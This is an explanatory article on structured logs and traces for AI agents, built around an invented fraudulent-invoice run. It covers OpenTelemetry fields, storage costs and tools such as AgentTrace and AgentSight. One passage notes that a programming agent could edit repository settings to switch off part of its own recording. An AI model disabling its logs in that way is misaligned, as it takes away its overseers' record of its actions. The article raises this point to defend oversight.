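# Structured logs of AI agents for risk analysis and trust calibration

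## What an agent trace is and what it is meant to provide

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and takes actions such as searching, editing files, sending messages and moving money. A structured log records those actions in fixed fields. Software writes the log while the agent works, so that people and programs can later reconstruct what happened. A trace is the part of the log that covers one task, from the request to the final message.

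Research on these records is recent. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 core studies, all from 2024 or later. It also cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of surveyed companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature model for governing them.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is the software around the model. The harness builds the model's input and reads its output. If the output is a request to run a function (a tool call), the harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A run is one pass from the user's request to that final message. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which explains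 how the company's programming agent works, also uses "harness" to mean the software that provides the loop and the execution logic.

Besides passing messages, the harness typically limits the number of steps, the cost and the running time, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026). It also summarises the older parts of a run when the model's input grows too long, so late in a long run even the model's input is no longer a complete account of what the agent did. Because the harness has handled every input and tool call, it is the obvious place to keep a record.

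An invented example shows why anyone would want one. A company uses an agent to handle its accounts, and in one run the agent does the following:

1. It reads an email.
2. It extracts an invoice from the email.
3. It looks up the supplier in the company's database.
4. It overwrites the supplier's stored account number with the one on the invoice.
5. It checks the amount.
6. It pays 4,800 euros.
7. It reports "invoice paid".

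The account number was false, and the money has gone to a fraudster.

The final message is accurate but incomplete. A payment went out, and every tool call technically succeeded. *HTTP 200*, the code a web server returns for success, is the usual sign of health in cloud software, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that for an agent it is no evidence of correctness. The paper also describes how an agent's errors surface late. For example, an outdated memory record at step 3 can cause a failure at step 18. In the invoice run, the harmful step is the fourth, the loss occurs at the sixth, and the company may not find out until weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money.

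The company would have learned no more from a correct result. If the invoice had been genuine, the agent would still have overwritten the account number without any check, and its final message would have been the same two words. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that even a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls were justified.

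### Logs, events, spans, traces and metrics

A log is any collection of records that software writes as it runs. An event records something that happens at one moment, such as an error or a human approval. A span records one timed operation, including its start, end, attributes and a link to its parent, the operation that caused it. A trace holds all the spans and events of one run, joined by a shared identifier. A metric is a number that summarises many operations, such as the tokens an agent used in a day or the share of its tool calls that failed.

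In the invoice run, the root span, which has no parent, represents the whole task. The model calls and tool calls are spans beneath it, and one of those calls overwrites the account number.

The shared identifier matters when a request passes through several agents that keep separate logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents for IT operations, each of which writes its own log. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent it reached.

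Here is how step 4 might look in a free-text log:

`10:42:07 INFO supplier record updated successfully`

And here is a structured record of the same action, with invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Trace identifier | run-0417 |
| Span identifier | 4 |
| Parent span | root |
| Operation | tool call: update supplier |
| Start and end | 10:42:07.120 to 10:42:07.310 |
| Supplier | S-208 |
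| Item changed | account number |
| Old value | ending in 3391 |
| New value | ending in 7754 |
| Source of new value | invoice in email, step 2 |
| Status | success |

The record is structured because it follows a schema, which fixes the fields, types and meanings for every record. A single query can therefore find every run in which an account number changed and the new one came from an email. Programmers could put the same information in the free-text line, but their wording would vary (one might write "bank details changed"), and a search for one wording would miss the others.

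In their survey of log analysis, Wang and colleagues call agent logs *semi-structured*. The logging software fixes the type of each span, the name of the model and the links between parent and child spans, but the users' questions, the retrieved documents and the model's messages remain free text. In the record of step 1, for example, one field would contain a whole email. A program can find that field easily, but the schema doesn't help decide whether the email is fraudulent.

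### Monitoring and observability

Monitoring means watching signals that someone chose in advance. The company in the example might watch the share of failed tool calls, the length of each run and any payment above 10,000 euros, but the fraudulent run would trigger none of these alerts.

Observability is the ability to answer questions that nobody foresaw. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, describes it as asking questions about a system from the outside without knowing its inner workings. According to the primer, developers have recorded enough when they can troubleshoot a problem without adding more recording code.

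Once the company discovers the invoice fraud, it will want to know in which other runs the agent changed a supplier's account number and then paid that supplier. Nobody had thought to ask this before. An accountant can answer in minutes if the records hold the old and new account numbers. If they don't, recording them now will help only with future runs. The company can't find out by rerunning the old ones, because an agent may act differently on the same input.

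In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction between real-time monitoring and stored logs. They argue that real-time monitoring can find only the problems a company can recognise as they happen, so it suits clear rules such as spending caps or limits on which tools an agent may use. Analysts can examine stored logs later and more slowly, and can turn what they find into new rules for the monitor. After the fraud, for example, it would be easy to add an alarm for any run that both changes an account number and makes a payment.

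Deciding how much to keep is harder. *Towards an Agent Operating System* notes that a single model call is too small a unit to explain an agent's behaviour, but recording a full run takes a lot of resources. It also notes that a company running agents in live operation rarely sees how their behaviour varies across many runs of the same task.

### From web services to agents

The idea of a trace comes from large web services. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that Google had by then used in production for over two years. One web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, built by different teams. When a search was slow, engineers had no good way to tell which service was at fault, and even the most experienced routinely guessed wrong, according to the paper.

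Dapper gave each request a trace identifier and passed it along with every call from one machine to another. It recorded each call as a span, together with the identifier of the parent span, so that an engineer could rebuild the request as a tree. Google left Dapper on all the time because odd behaviour is often impossible to reproduce on demand. The traces also had uses that Dapper's designers had not anticipated, such as checking whether Google's applications were authenticating and encrypting their traffic as policy required.

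Two of Dapper's design choices suit agents poorly. One is that, to protect confidential data, Dapper stored the names of the methods that programs called but not the contents of those calls. The name is often enough to diagnose a slow search. In the invoice run, however, a span named "update supplier" with no account numbers would show that step 4 took place but not what was wrong with it.

Google also chose to sample requests, because tracing every one raised the average response time of a web search cluster by 16.3%. The first production version kept about one trace in 1,024. Sigelman and colleagues reasoned that in a busy service any pattern worth noticing will turn up thousands of times, but this doesn't hold for a fraudulent payment, which may turn up only once. They add that services with little traffic can trace every request. An accounts agent with a few hundred invoices a day surely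 qualifies, so it can avoid sampling. The main difficulty is the contents of the traces, because the emails and prompts that explain an agent's actions are the kind of data that Google declined to store.

The case for keeping such records of AI agents took shape in 2024, in two fairly separate literatures. Chan and colleagues, writing about governance, define *visibility* as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. They compare it to how employers supervise staff and shareholders check on managers. One of their worries is that an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human notices. They assess real-time monitoring, identifiers that mark an agent's outputs, and activity logs, which record some of an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can trace a harm to its source.

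Both the company that runs the agent and the provider of a tool could keep activity logs, which would record different things. In the invoice case, the company's log could show where the new account number came from, and the bank's log could show where the money went. Chan and colleagues do not call for immediate adoption, mostly because of privacy. If agents take over much of what a person does, their logs would record much of that person's activity.

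Dong, Lu and Zhu (2024), in *AgentOps*, searched GitHub and Google for tools that developers could use to observe agents, and selected 17 (their table lists 16). Every tool in the table offered tracing, but most existing tools concentrated on prompts and model-call metrics, with little support for an agent's goals, plans and tools. Dong and colleagues therefore proposed separate types of span for reasoning, planning, tool use and other activities, including guardrails, the rules that block or filter an agent's actions. They based this scheme on product documentation and earlier papers, and left validating it in real cases to future work.

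### The promised benefits and the evidence they need

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents the design of a logging framework for agents and claims that structured logs can enable more reliable deployment, fine-grained risk analysis and informed trust calibration. It reports no experiment on any of these benefits, and each would need its own kind of evidence.

**Reliable deployment** means that agents in real use fail less often, or that their operators repair them faster and the repairs last. A fair test would give two groups of engineers the same faulty agents, one group with full traces and the other with only the final messages and ordinary logs, and compare how often and how quickly each group finds the cause. The repair must also work. An engineer who traces the fraud to step 4 might require a person to confirm any new account number by telephone. This makes the agent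 more reliable only if later false invoices go unpaid and genuine ones still get paid.

**Fine-grained risk analysis** means estimating risk for particular kinds of action instead of for the agent as a whole. Suppose 20 of 10,000 runs end in a false payment, an overall rate of 0.2%. If traces show that the agent changed an account number in 400 runs, and all 20 losses fall among those, the rate is 5% in that group and zero in the rest, so the company knows which runs to check. But a search through enough fields in past runs will nearly always turn up some pattern. To confirm this one, the company has to test whether the estimate based on it predicts losses in new runs better than the overall rate does.

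**Trust calibration**, a term from research on how people use automation, is the match between how much a user trusts an agent on a kind of task and how reliable the agent is on it. Better calibration can mean less trust as well as more. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) plausibly argues that consumers are unlikely to entrust agents with consequential activities without visibility, but a calibrated user would trust an unreliable agent less after seeing its record. Chan and colleagues warn that people already rely on some automated systems more than is warranted.

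A test of calibration would therefore compare which runs users accept when one group sees only the final message and another also sees information from the trace. Both groups would see the same mixture of correct and faulty runs. If the traces help, the second group will accept fewer of the faulty runs and about as many of the correct ones. If it accepts more of both, the display has only made people more trusting, and if it accepts fewer of both, only more suspicious. The result could depend on how the screen presents the trace. A clerk who reads "account number changed in this run, source: email" may phone to check the change. But if the screen shows seven green ticks, one for each step that ran without an error, the clerk may feel surer of the false payment than if it had said only "invoice paid".

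## Choosing the fields of the record

The clerk can read "account number changed in this run, source: email" only if software recorded both facts while the agent was working. Someone therefore has to choose the fields before anything goes wrong. A sensible way is to start from the questions people will later ask about a run and work out what information would answer each one.

### From questions to fields

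After the invoice fraud, the company would want to know what the agent saw, what it did, what changed, who had authorised it, and which model was running, and with what settings. Someone in finance would also ask what the run cost.

The agent received only the text in the model's input. This may differ from what reached the company, because a mail tool can pass on the body of an email but drop the headers, which help identify the server that sent it. To reconstruct what the agent received, an investigator needs the full input of each model call: the instructions, the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, and the earlier messages and tool results. If the harness replaced some of these with a summary, the record needs the summary too.

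The name, arguments, times and result of every tool call are enough to record what the agent did, but not to determine what changed. A tool might return "success" after overwriting an account number with an identical one, or after sending a change that the database later rejects. To know the effect, the company has to record the stored value before the call and read it again afterwards.

Recording an agent's authority for an action takes several fields. For example, a clerk may have started the run, the agent may have logged in to the supplier database under its own account, and a company rule may have let it edit supplier records without asking anyone. The record should identify the person, the credentials, the rule and any approval. If nobody had to approve the change, the approval field should contain "none required", because an empty field could also mean that the software failed to record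 an approval.

The record needs two fields for the model, because the model named in a request can differ from the one that responds. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which defines fields for model calls and tool calls, gives `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as examples of a requested and a responding model. The model's settings are also worth recording, but they don't make a run repeatable. Even a seed, a number sent with a request to reduce random variation, only makes the same result more likely.

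The resources an agent uses are mostly time and tokens, the units of text in which providers usually bill. OpenTelemetry's total for input tokens already includes cached tokens (input that the provider has stored from an earlier call), so an analyst who adds the cached-token field to the input total will count those tokens twice. If a call has 12,000 input tokens and 9,000 of them came from the cache, the analyst will get 21,000 instead of 12,000.

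### Why more data is not always better evidence

Which fields matter depends on the question. An engineer looking for the slowest step needs only names and times. An investigator who wants to know whether the company had told the agent to verify new account numbers needs the agent's instructions.

Extra records can also mislead by making one source look like several. In the invoice run, the false account number appears in the email, the extracted invoice, the arguments of the update, the supplier database and the payment. All five entries trace back to the same email, so their agreement does not confirm the number. Calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had would provide better evidence than all five.

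The structure of the record also affects how easy it is to search. The OpenTelemetry conventions used to record each message of a conversation as a separate event. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, explains that the project reorganised the chat history because long conversations produced too many events and these were hard to query.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Semantic conventions are shared schemas that make records from different programs comparable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* outlines the conventions for language models and agents. They cover spans, events and metrics, with additions for providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

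Each field has a requirement level. A *required* field must always be present. A *conditionally required* field must be present in stated circumstances, as an error type must be if the operation failed. A *recommended* field should normally be present. Software records an *opt-in* field only if someone turns it on.

Four kinds of span do most of the work for agents:

- `invoke_workflow` covers a process that coordinates several agents.
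- `invoke_agent` covers one agent working on a task.
- `chat` covers one call to a model. There are similar names for other kinds of model call.
- `execute_tool` covers one execution of a tool.

The only required fields for a model call are the type of operation and the provider. The provider is the recording software's best guess, because many companies offer models through the same interface as OpenAI. For a tool execution, only the type of operation is required. The tool's name is recommended, though Greptime lists a later change, in version 1.41, that makes the name a required part of the span's title.

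OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes calls to a remote agent service from calls to agents that run in the same program as their caller. If the company in the example rented its accounts agent from a provider, the company's trace might contain only one span for the whole job and no record of step 4, unless the provider shared its spans.

The same page restricts `invoke_workflow` to software that can reliably distinguish a workflow from a single agent. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, should report workflows because it has a separate concept of a "crew". ADK, another framework, should not report them because it treats a coordinating agent as an agent. An analyst who counts workflows across both frameworks will miss the ones built with ADK.

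Here is the invoice run as a tree of spans. Tool executions keep the step numbers from the original example, and m1 to m7 are the model calls between them:

```
invoke_agent accounts-agent            root
├── chat                               m1
├── execute_tool read_email            1
├── chat                               m2
├── execute_tool extract_invoice       2
├── chat                               m3
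├── execute_tool look_up_supplier      3
├── chat                               m4
├── execute_tool update_supplier       4
├── chat                               m5
├── execute_tool check_amount          5
├── chat                               m6
├── execute_tool pay_invoice           6
└── chat                               m7  (step 7: "invoice paid")
```

The seven steps have become 14 spans. If the company had one agent for reading invoices and another for paying them, the trace could have an `invoke_workflow` span at the top and two `invoke_agent` spans below it.

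The root is the parent of every other span here. Parent links don't record which data an operation used, so the tree doesn't show that the account number in span 4 came from span 2. OpenTelemetry lets a span carry links to spans other than its parent, so the company could link span 4 to span 2. The tree also doesn't show directly that m4 requested the update. The conventions include a tool call identifier for this, which appears both in the model's output and on the tool span.

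The main attributes answer some of the company's questions much better than others:

| Question | Fields in the generative AI conventions | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Identifier of the original email |
| What did it do? | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, `error.type` | Usually nothing |
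| What changed? | None | Item, old value, new value |
| Who authorised it? | None | Person, credentials, rule, approval |
| Which model and settings? | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.request.temperature`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Version of the instructions |
| What did it cost? | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Prices |

The lack of authority fields is a wider problem in agent logging. The lack of fields for changes is easier to understand, since agents can change things as different as a supplier's account number and a line of program code, but it means each company has to define its own fields.

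Besides spans, the conventions have an event for evaluations, which records the grade a person or program gave to an agent's work. Greptime dates this event to version 1.38. OpenTelemetry's attribute list, *Gen AI*, has four fields for it: the name of the measure, a score, a label and an explanation. The label is useful because a score of 1 might mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. None of the four fields identifies the evaluator, so the company should add that itself. A narrow evaluation can miss the harm. An evaluator that checks only whether the agent did what the user asked would probably pass the fraudulent run, because the user asked for a payment and the agent made one.

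OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools on other servers, which Greptime says arrived in version 1.39. According to OpenTelemetry's page on model and tool spans, agent software should record tool executions unless other software reliably covers them all, and MCP software may record them too. A company that turns on both kinds of recording should check how many spans one tool call produces, because it may otherwise count a single payment twice.

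### Message content is off by default

By default, OpenTelemetry's recording software should leave instructions, user messages and model outputs out of its traces. The arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry explains that message content is often large and sensitive, and that storing it may be expensive or conflict with regulations, particularly privacy law. It adds that fewer people may be entitled to see user data than operational data.

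A company that wants to keep the message content can put it on the spans themselves, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for settings such as testing before release. For live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference on the span.

The code that uploads content to the separate store should run even for spans that the company discards to save space, so the store could end up with messages that no remaining span refers to. OpenTelemetry's page also had only a "TODO" where a common format for references to the stored content should be, so one vendor's software might be unable to follow references that another vendor's software wrote.

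Without content, the company's traces have the same limitation as Dapper's. OpenObserve, another vendor, points out that an engineer usually has to read the prompt and the response to debug a bad model response. In the invoice run, the engineer would see only that `update_supplier` ran for 190 milliseconds and returned no error.

The company could still use the trace to list every run in which the agent called `update_supplier` and then `pay_invoice`, though the list would include harmless changes to addresses and telephone numbers. The company would also be unable to match a model's request exactly to the tool's execution, because the model's identifier for the request is inside the output message. The order of the spans is enough to pair them in this run, but it might not be if the model requested several updates at once.

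As a compromise between recording everything and recording nothing, the company can add a few fields of its own, such as "item changed: account number" and "source: email", and find the affected runs without storing any emails on the spans. Replacing each account number with a hash, a code computed from the number, would let analysts spot the same account in two runs. But a ten-digit number has only 10 billion possible values, so a computer that tries a billion a second could recover it from the hash within ten seconds. The calculation should therefore also include a secret key.

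### An unfinished standard and its rivals

In May 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts OpenTelemetry, declared the project ready for widespread production use (*Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, 2026). OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are much less settled, and the project's overview lists their status as "Development".

OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions have also moved to a separate repository. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers there and warns that the old page is no longer maintained, and the project's list of attributes marks the current generative AI fields as moved there. According to its public listing, the repository (OpenTelemetry, 2026) dates from 5 May and covers generative AI, MCP and the additions for particular providers. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article by Boyu Wang (2026) for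 the vendor TrueFoundry, places the move in June and adds that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Wang's article is the only source here for the claim about the release.

OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes a test in which agents write the recording code for other software. A program called Weaver then checks the resulting records against the semantic conventions, and engineers review the code. This check can catch a missing or misnamed field, but it can't confirm that the account number in a correctly named field belongs to the supplier.

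Renamed fields make old runs harder to analyse. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` has become `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. A query that uses only the new names will silently miss the older records.

Upgrading the software may not help either. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording software to keep using version 1.36 or earlier of its schema unless the user selects the latest version in a setting. Greptime says the details of tool calls were added in version 1.38, so a company on the old default may have no standard field on the tool span for the arguments of step 4. Each record should include the version of the schema it follows.

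Several other schemas compete with these conventions or build on them. *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions Extension for Large Language Models*, by Kleinman, Gazit and Friedman, adds attributes for debugging prompts, responses and token use, and had four releases in March 2026 alone. Arize AI's OpenInference also builds on OpenTelemetry but uses its own attribute names, such as `llm.model_name`. Dong and colleagues' scheme has separate spans for planning and guardrails, and *AgentTrace* sorts its records into three "surfaces".

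Products can also require more than the conventions they follow. Honeycomb, which sells observability software, requires a conversation identifier on every span of a conversation, but OpenTelemetry requires one only when it is available.

For a company with one agent, which of these schemas it chooses matters less than using it consistently. Someone comparing agents from several vendors has to translate between their schemas. This is easy when only the field names differ, but if one vendor didn't record approvals, translation can't supply them.

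### Step 4 in full

The following record of step 4 combines OpenTelemetry's fields with the company's own. The values are invented, as before.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | run-0417 | Joins the record to the rest of the run |
| Span identifier | 4 | Gives other records something to refer to |
| Parent span | root | Identifies the operation that started this one |
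| Schema version | 3 | Lets an analyst look up what the fields meant at the time |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Separates tool executions from model calls |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `update_supplier` | Identifies the tool |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | call-81c | Matches the request in the output of m4 |
| Requesting model call | m4 | Leads to the model, its settings, its input and its token use |
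| `gen_ai.agent.name` | accounts-agent | Identifies the agent |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | 2026-09-01 | Helps to find other runs with the same setup |
| Start and end | 10:42:07.120 to 10:42:07.310 | Gives the order of events and the duration |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | S-208, account ending in 7754 | Records what the model requested |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | "updated" | Records what the tool returned |
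| Status | success | Means only that the call ended without an error |
| Item changed | account number | Separates this from a change of address |
| Old value | ending in 3391 | Shows what the agent replaced |
| New value | ending in 7754, read back afterwards | Confirms that the database accepted the change |
| Source of new value | invoice in email, step 2 | Leads an investigator to the email |
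| Email identifier | msg-5520 | Finds the original, including its headers |
| Requested by | clerk 17 | Identifies the person who started the run |
| Credentials | the agent's own database account | Shows whose access the agent used |
| Rule | agents may edit supplier records | Identifies the permission that the company may want to change |
| Approval | none required | Rules out an approval that the software failed to record |

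The record shows only the last four digits of the old value, so nobody can restore the supplier's real account number from this record alone. The company would need a copy of the full number in a restricted store or a database backup.

The harness can fill in most of these fields directly, but it has to infer the source, because the model doesn't normally label where it found a number. The harness can search the earlier tool results for the full new account number. It would find a match in the extracted invoice and in the email, but not in the supplier record from step 3. This shows where the model could have found the number. If two unrelated documents had contained it, both would remain possible sources.

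### How much to record

To estimate how large such records would be, suppose a company is choosing between three sets of fields for the 14 spans of the invoice run. The sizes below are assumptions, and the totals are calculated from them.

A minimal set of fields consists of the identifiers, times, status, operation type, and the names of the agent and the tool. At about 300 bytes per span, the run's 14 spans take about 4,200 bytes.

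A standard set of fields adds the model, its settings, the token counts and the company's own fields for changes and authority. At about 1,000 bytes each, 14 spans take up about 14,000 bytes.

A forensic set adds the complete content of every model call and tool call. Most of its size comes from repetition, because the harness sends the model the whole history each time. Suppose that the first call contains 9,000 bytes of instructions, tool descriptions and user request. Step 1 adds 20,000 bytes, nearly all of it the email and its invoice, and each later tool call adds 1,000. The seven inputs, in thousands of bytes, are then:

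9 + 29 + 30 + 31 + 32 + 33 + 34 = 198

The tool spans hold another 25,000 bytes of arguments and results, and the seven model outputs take 500 bytes each, or 3,500 in total. With the standard fields, the run takes up 14,000 + 198,000 + 25,000 + 3,500 = 240,500 bytes.

At 300 invoices a day, or 109,500 a year, the three sets compare as follows:

| | Minimal | Standard | Forensic |
|---|---|---|---|
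| Bytes per run | 4,200 | 14,000 | 240,500 |
| Storage per year | 0.46 GB | 1.5 GB | 26 GB |
| Which runs updated a supplier and then paid? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the account number change? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did anyone approve the change? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which model responded, and how many tokens did it use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What did the instructions say about new account numbers? | No | No | Yes |
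| What did the email say? | No | Only if the mail server still has it | Yes |
| Did the new account belong to the supplier? | No | No | No |

For an agent like this one, the sensitivity of the emails is a much better reason to leave content out than the cost of storage, since even the forensic set would fit on a cheap memory stick. The last row of the table shows that even the largest set can't replace a phone call to the supplier.

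Long runs are another matter. If the first input has *b* bytes and each step adds *a* bytes, the inputs of *n* model calls add up to

*nb* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. If the history starts at 9,000 bytes and grows by 1,000 at each step, the total for 200 calls is 1.8 + 19.9 = 21.7 million bytes, unless the harness shortens the history along the way. Only 9,000 + 199 × 1,000 = 208,000 bytes, about a hundredth of the total, are distinct text.

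A log can save space by storing each piece of text once and giving every model call a list of references to the pieces in its input. In the invoice run, the distinct text takes 34,500 bytes, including the final message. The seven calls need 35 references of 64 bytes each, or 2,240 bytes. With the standard fields, the total is 50,740 bytes, about a fifth of the full copy, and an investigator can still rebuild every input exactly.

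A company could also keep the standard set for every run and the full content only for risky ones, such as those in which the agent changes an account number. If this happens in 4% of runs, as in the earlier example of 400 in 10,000, the average is 14,000 + 0.04 × 226,500 = 23,060 bytes per run, even without removing the repetition. The harness would have to hold the content until the end of each run, because the email arrives at step 1 but the account number changes only at step 4. However, someone has to decide in advance which runs are risky. If the next fraud involves, for example, a false invoice from a newly created supplier instead of a changed account number, the company will already have deleted the email.

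## Capturing the record while the agent runs

Different programs can record different parts of a run. In the invoice example, the harness handles each tool call, the supplier database holds the account number before and after step 4, and only the operating system can list every program that a tool starts. A company that wants all of this has to record in several places, and a different team or vendor may control each one.

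### Four places to record

Developers usually record from inside the agent's code with wrappers, which are functions that stand in for other functions. A wrapper records the time and the arguments, calls the original function and records the result. Many frameworks also let developers supply a callback, a recording function that runs whenever a model call or tool call begins or ends. Both methods can record anything in the program's memory, including a plan that the agent has not yet acted on. They miss any function that the developer forgot to cover and anything that happens in other programs.

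XPerf, the software that Wang, Zhou and colleagues present in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026), reduces the risk that developers forget to mark a function for logging. It wraps the shared libraries through which agents call models, so it records those calls without changes to the agent. Tools have no such common interface, so developers who build an agent from scratch must mark each tool with a line of code. Whenever a call starts, XPerf checks whether another call ended in the previous 20 milliseconds. If none did, it reports the gap as code that someone probably forgot to mark.

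A company that buys an agent usually depends on the records the vendor built into the harness. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists the events that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can record. One event shows whether a tool call went ahead automatically or after a user approved it, which supplies part of the information about authority missing from OpenTelemetry's fields. Claude Code doesn't record these events until someone turns recording on, and even then it leaves out prompts and tool arguments by default.

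The settings also determine who can stop the recording. According to Anthropic, the settings files in a code repository can't turn on Claude Code's recording or choose where the data goes, but they can turn off part of the recording unless the company's managed settings (or a few other sources) set the same option. A programming agent may be able to edit those files, so a company that relies on these records should set the option centrally.

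A gateway is a server that tool calls pass through on their way to the tools. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes one as a shared control point between agents and tool servers. It can record the requests and responses of every agent that uses it, whichever framework the agent's developers chose. In the invoice run, it could record the new account number in the arguments of `update_supplier`, but it would record the email only if the mail tool's calls also went through it. It would not record the model's reasoning or commands the agent ran on its own machine.

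Gateways and similar go-betweens are also useful when a company can't change an agent's code. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a measurement toolkit that traces closed agents, including Codex and Claude Code, by intercepting their model and tool traffic and their actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The toolkit converts everything it intercepts into one schema.

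The operating system can record program launches, file access and network connections, regardless of what the agent's own code records. The amount of activity behind one tool call can vary widely between frameworks. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten agent frameworks on the same 11 programming tasks. A tool call set off a median of 117.2 program launches in MetaGPT and 3.0 in CAMEL. A trace with one `execute_tool` span per call would not show this difference.

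| Place | What it can record | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | Function calls, plans, model inputs and outputs | Functions nobody wrapped, other programs | The agent's developers |
| Harness | Model calls, tool calls, approvals | What a tool does once it has started | The vendor, within the company's settings |
| Gateway | Requests to the tools behind it, and their responses | Reasoning text, local commands, often the identity of the run | The team that runs the gateway |
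| Operating system | Program launches, file access, network connections | The reasons for actions | The machine's administrators |

The measured duration of a tool call can depend on which part of the software measures it. *TraceLab* (2026) compares two timings for 253,391 tool calls by Codex. From the model's request to the returned result, the calls took 418.1 hours in total, but the component that executed them recorded only 341.5 hours. For the most common tool, which runs shell commands, the totals were 97.8 and 33.8 hours. The paper suggests that some of the longest gaps come from waiting for approval. An engineer with only the component's figures would conclude that the commands were quick and not know how long users had waited.

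### AgentTrace: recording from inside

AgentTrace, by AlSayyad and colleagues, is a Python package that records from inside the agent's code. The developer passes the agent to a function that replaces the agent's public methods (the functions that other code may call) with wrapped versions.

The paper writes logging as a function, *L*(*S* : *E* : *C*) → *R*, which turns a surface *S*, the content of an event *E* and its context *C* into a structured record *R*. A surface is a kind of activity, and there are three:

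| Surface | What it covers | Possible record at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Calls to the agent's methods, with timings and results | `update_supplier` started, then completed after 190 ms |
| Cognitive | Prompts, model outputs, reasoning text, plans | "The invoice has new bank details, so I will update them" |
| Contextual | Web requests, databases, caches, files | An update to the supplier table, one row affected |

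All records share an envelope, a set of fields around the content that holds the event's identifier, the surface, the trace and span identifiers, the time, the agent's name and a level. With these fields, an analyst can collect the three records of step 4 in one query. However, the paper's lists of these fields don't include the parent span, so someone with only AgentTrace's local files may have to work out from the times which operation caused which.

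The wrapper does the following each time the agent calls a method:

1. It creates a span identifier, and either creates a trace identifier or continues with the existing one.
2. It records a start event with the agent's name, the method's name and a summary of the arguments.
3. It notes the time and calls the original method.
4. If the result contains marked reasoning text, it removes that text from the result and records it as a cognitive event.
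5. It records a completion event with the duration and a summary of the result, and returns the result to the agent.
6. If something in steps 3 to 5 raises an error, it records an error event with the duration and then raises the same error again, so that the agent can handle it as usual.

Writing the start event before the call is a good choice. If the program crashes halfway through a payment, the log will contain a start without a completion, and the company will know to check with the bank.

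Step 4 is riskier because the agent receives a different result than it would without logging. This doesn't matter if the rest of the code needs only the answer. But if the agent normally includes its earlier reasoning in the next model call, turning on AgentTrace could change the agent's behavior.

AgentTrace logs summaries of arguments and results to keep its records short. The paper doesn't specify how much detail a summary keeps. If the summary of step 4 were "two text arguments", it would save space but omit the account number.

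AgentTrace writes operational and cognitive events to both local files and OpenTelemetry, but it keeps contextual events mainly as OpenTelemetry spans. OpenTelemetry captures these events by patching common web request and database libraries while the program runs. If the developer leaves OpenTelemetry off, the local file will show that the agent called `update_supplier` but not that a database row changed, unless the developer records the change by hand.

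AlSayyad and colleagues also decided that a logging failure should never stop the agent. If AgentTrace can't reach the server that collects the spans, it writes to local files instead. The wrapper's code seems to make this goal harder to meet, because it extracts the reasoning text and records the completion event inside the part that catches errors. If either step failed, the wrapper would report that the agent's method had failed, even if the payment had gone through. The recording functions must therefore handle all their own errors and, according to the paper, they do.

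An agent that answers questions about opening hours can reasonably keep running when the harness can't write to the log. For payments, a company might prefer that the harness refuse to send money when it can't write the record.

The paper claims that AgentTrace has low overhead because a successful call typically produces only two events and the software sends spans in batches in the background. It reports no measurement of overhead, and no user study to support its claim about trust calibration.

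### AgentSight: recording from the operating system

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose recording an agent's activity from outside, at the network and the kernel (the core of the operating system), which are the boundaries an agent has to cross to have any effect. This method is called boundary interception. They argue against recording inside the agent because frameworks change so often that the recording code needs constant updates, and because a single shell command can take the agent's activity out of that code's reach.

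AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The kernel checks each program before loading it to make sure it will finish and won't access memory improperly.

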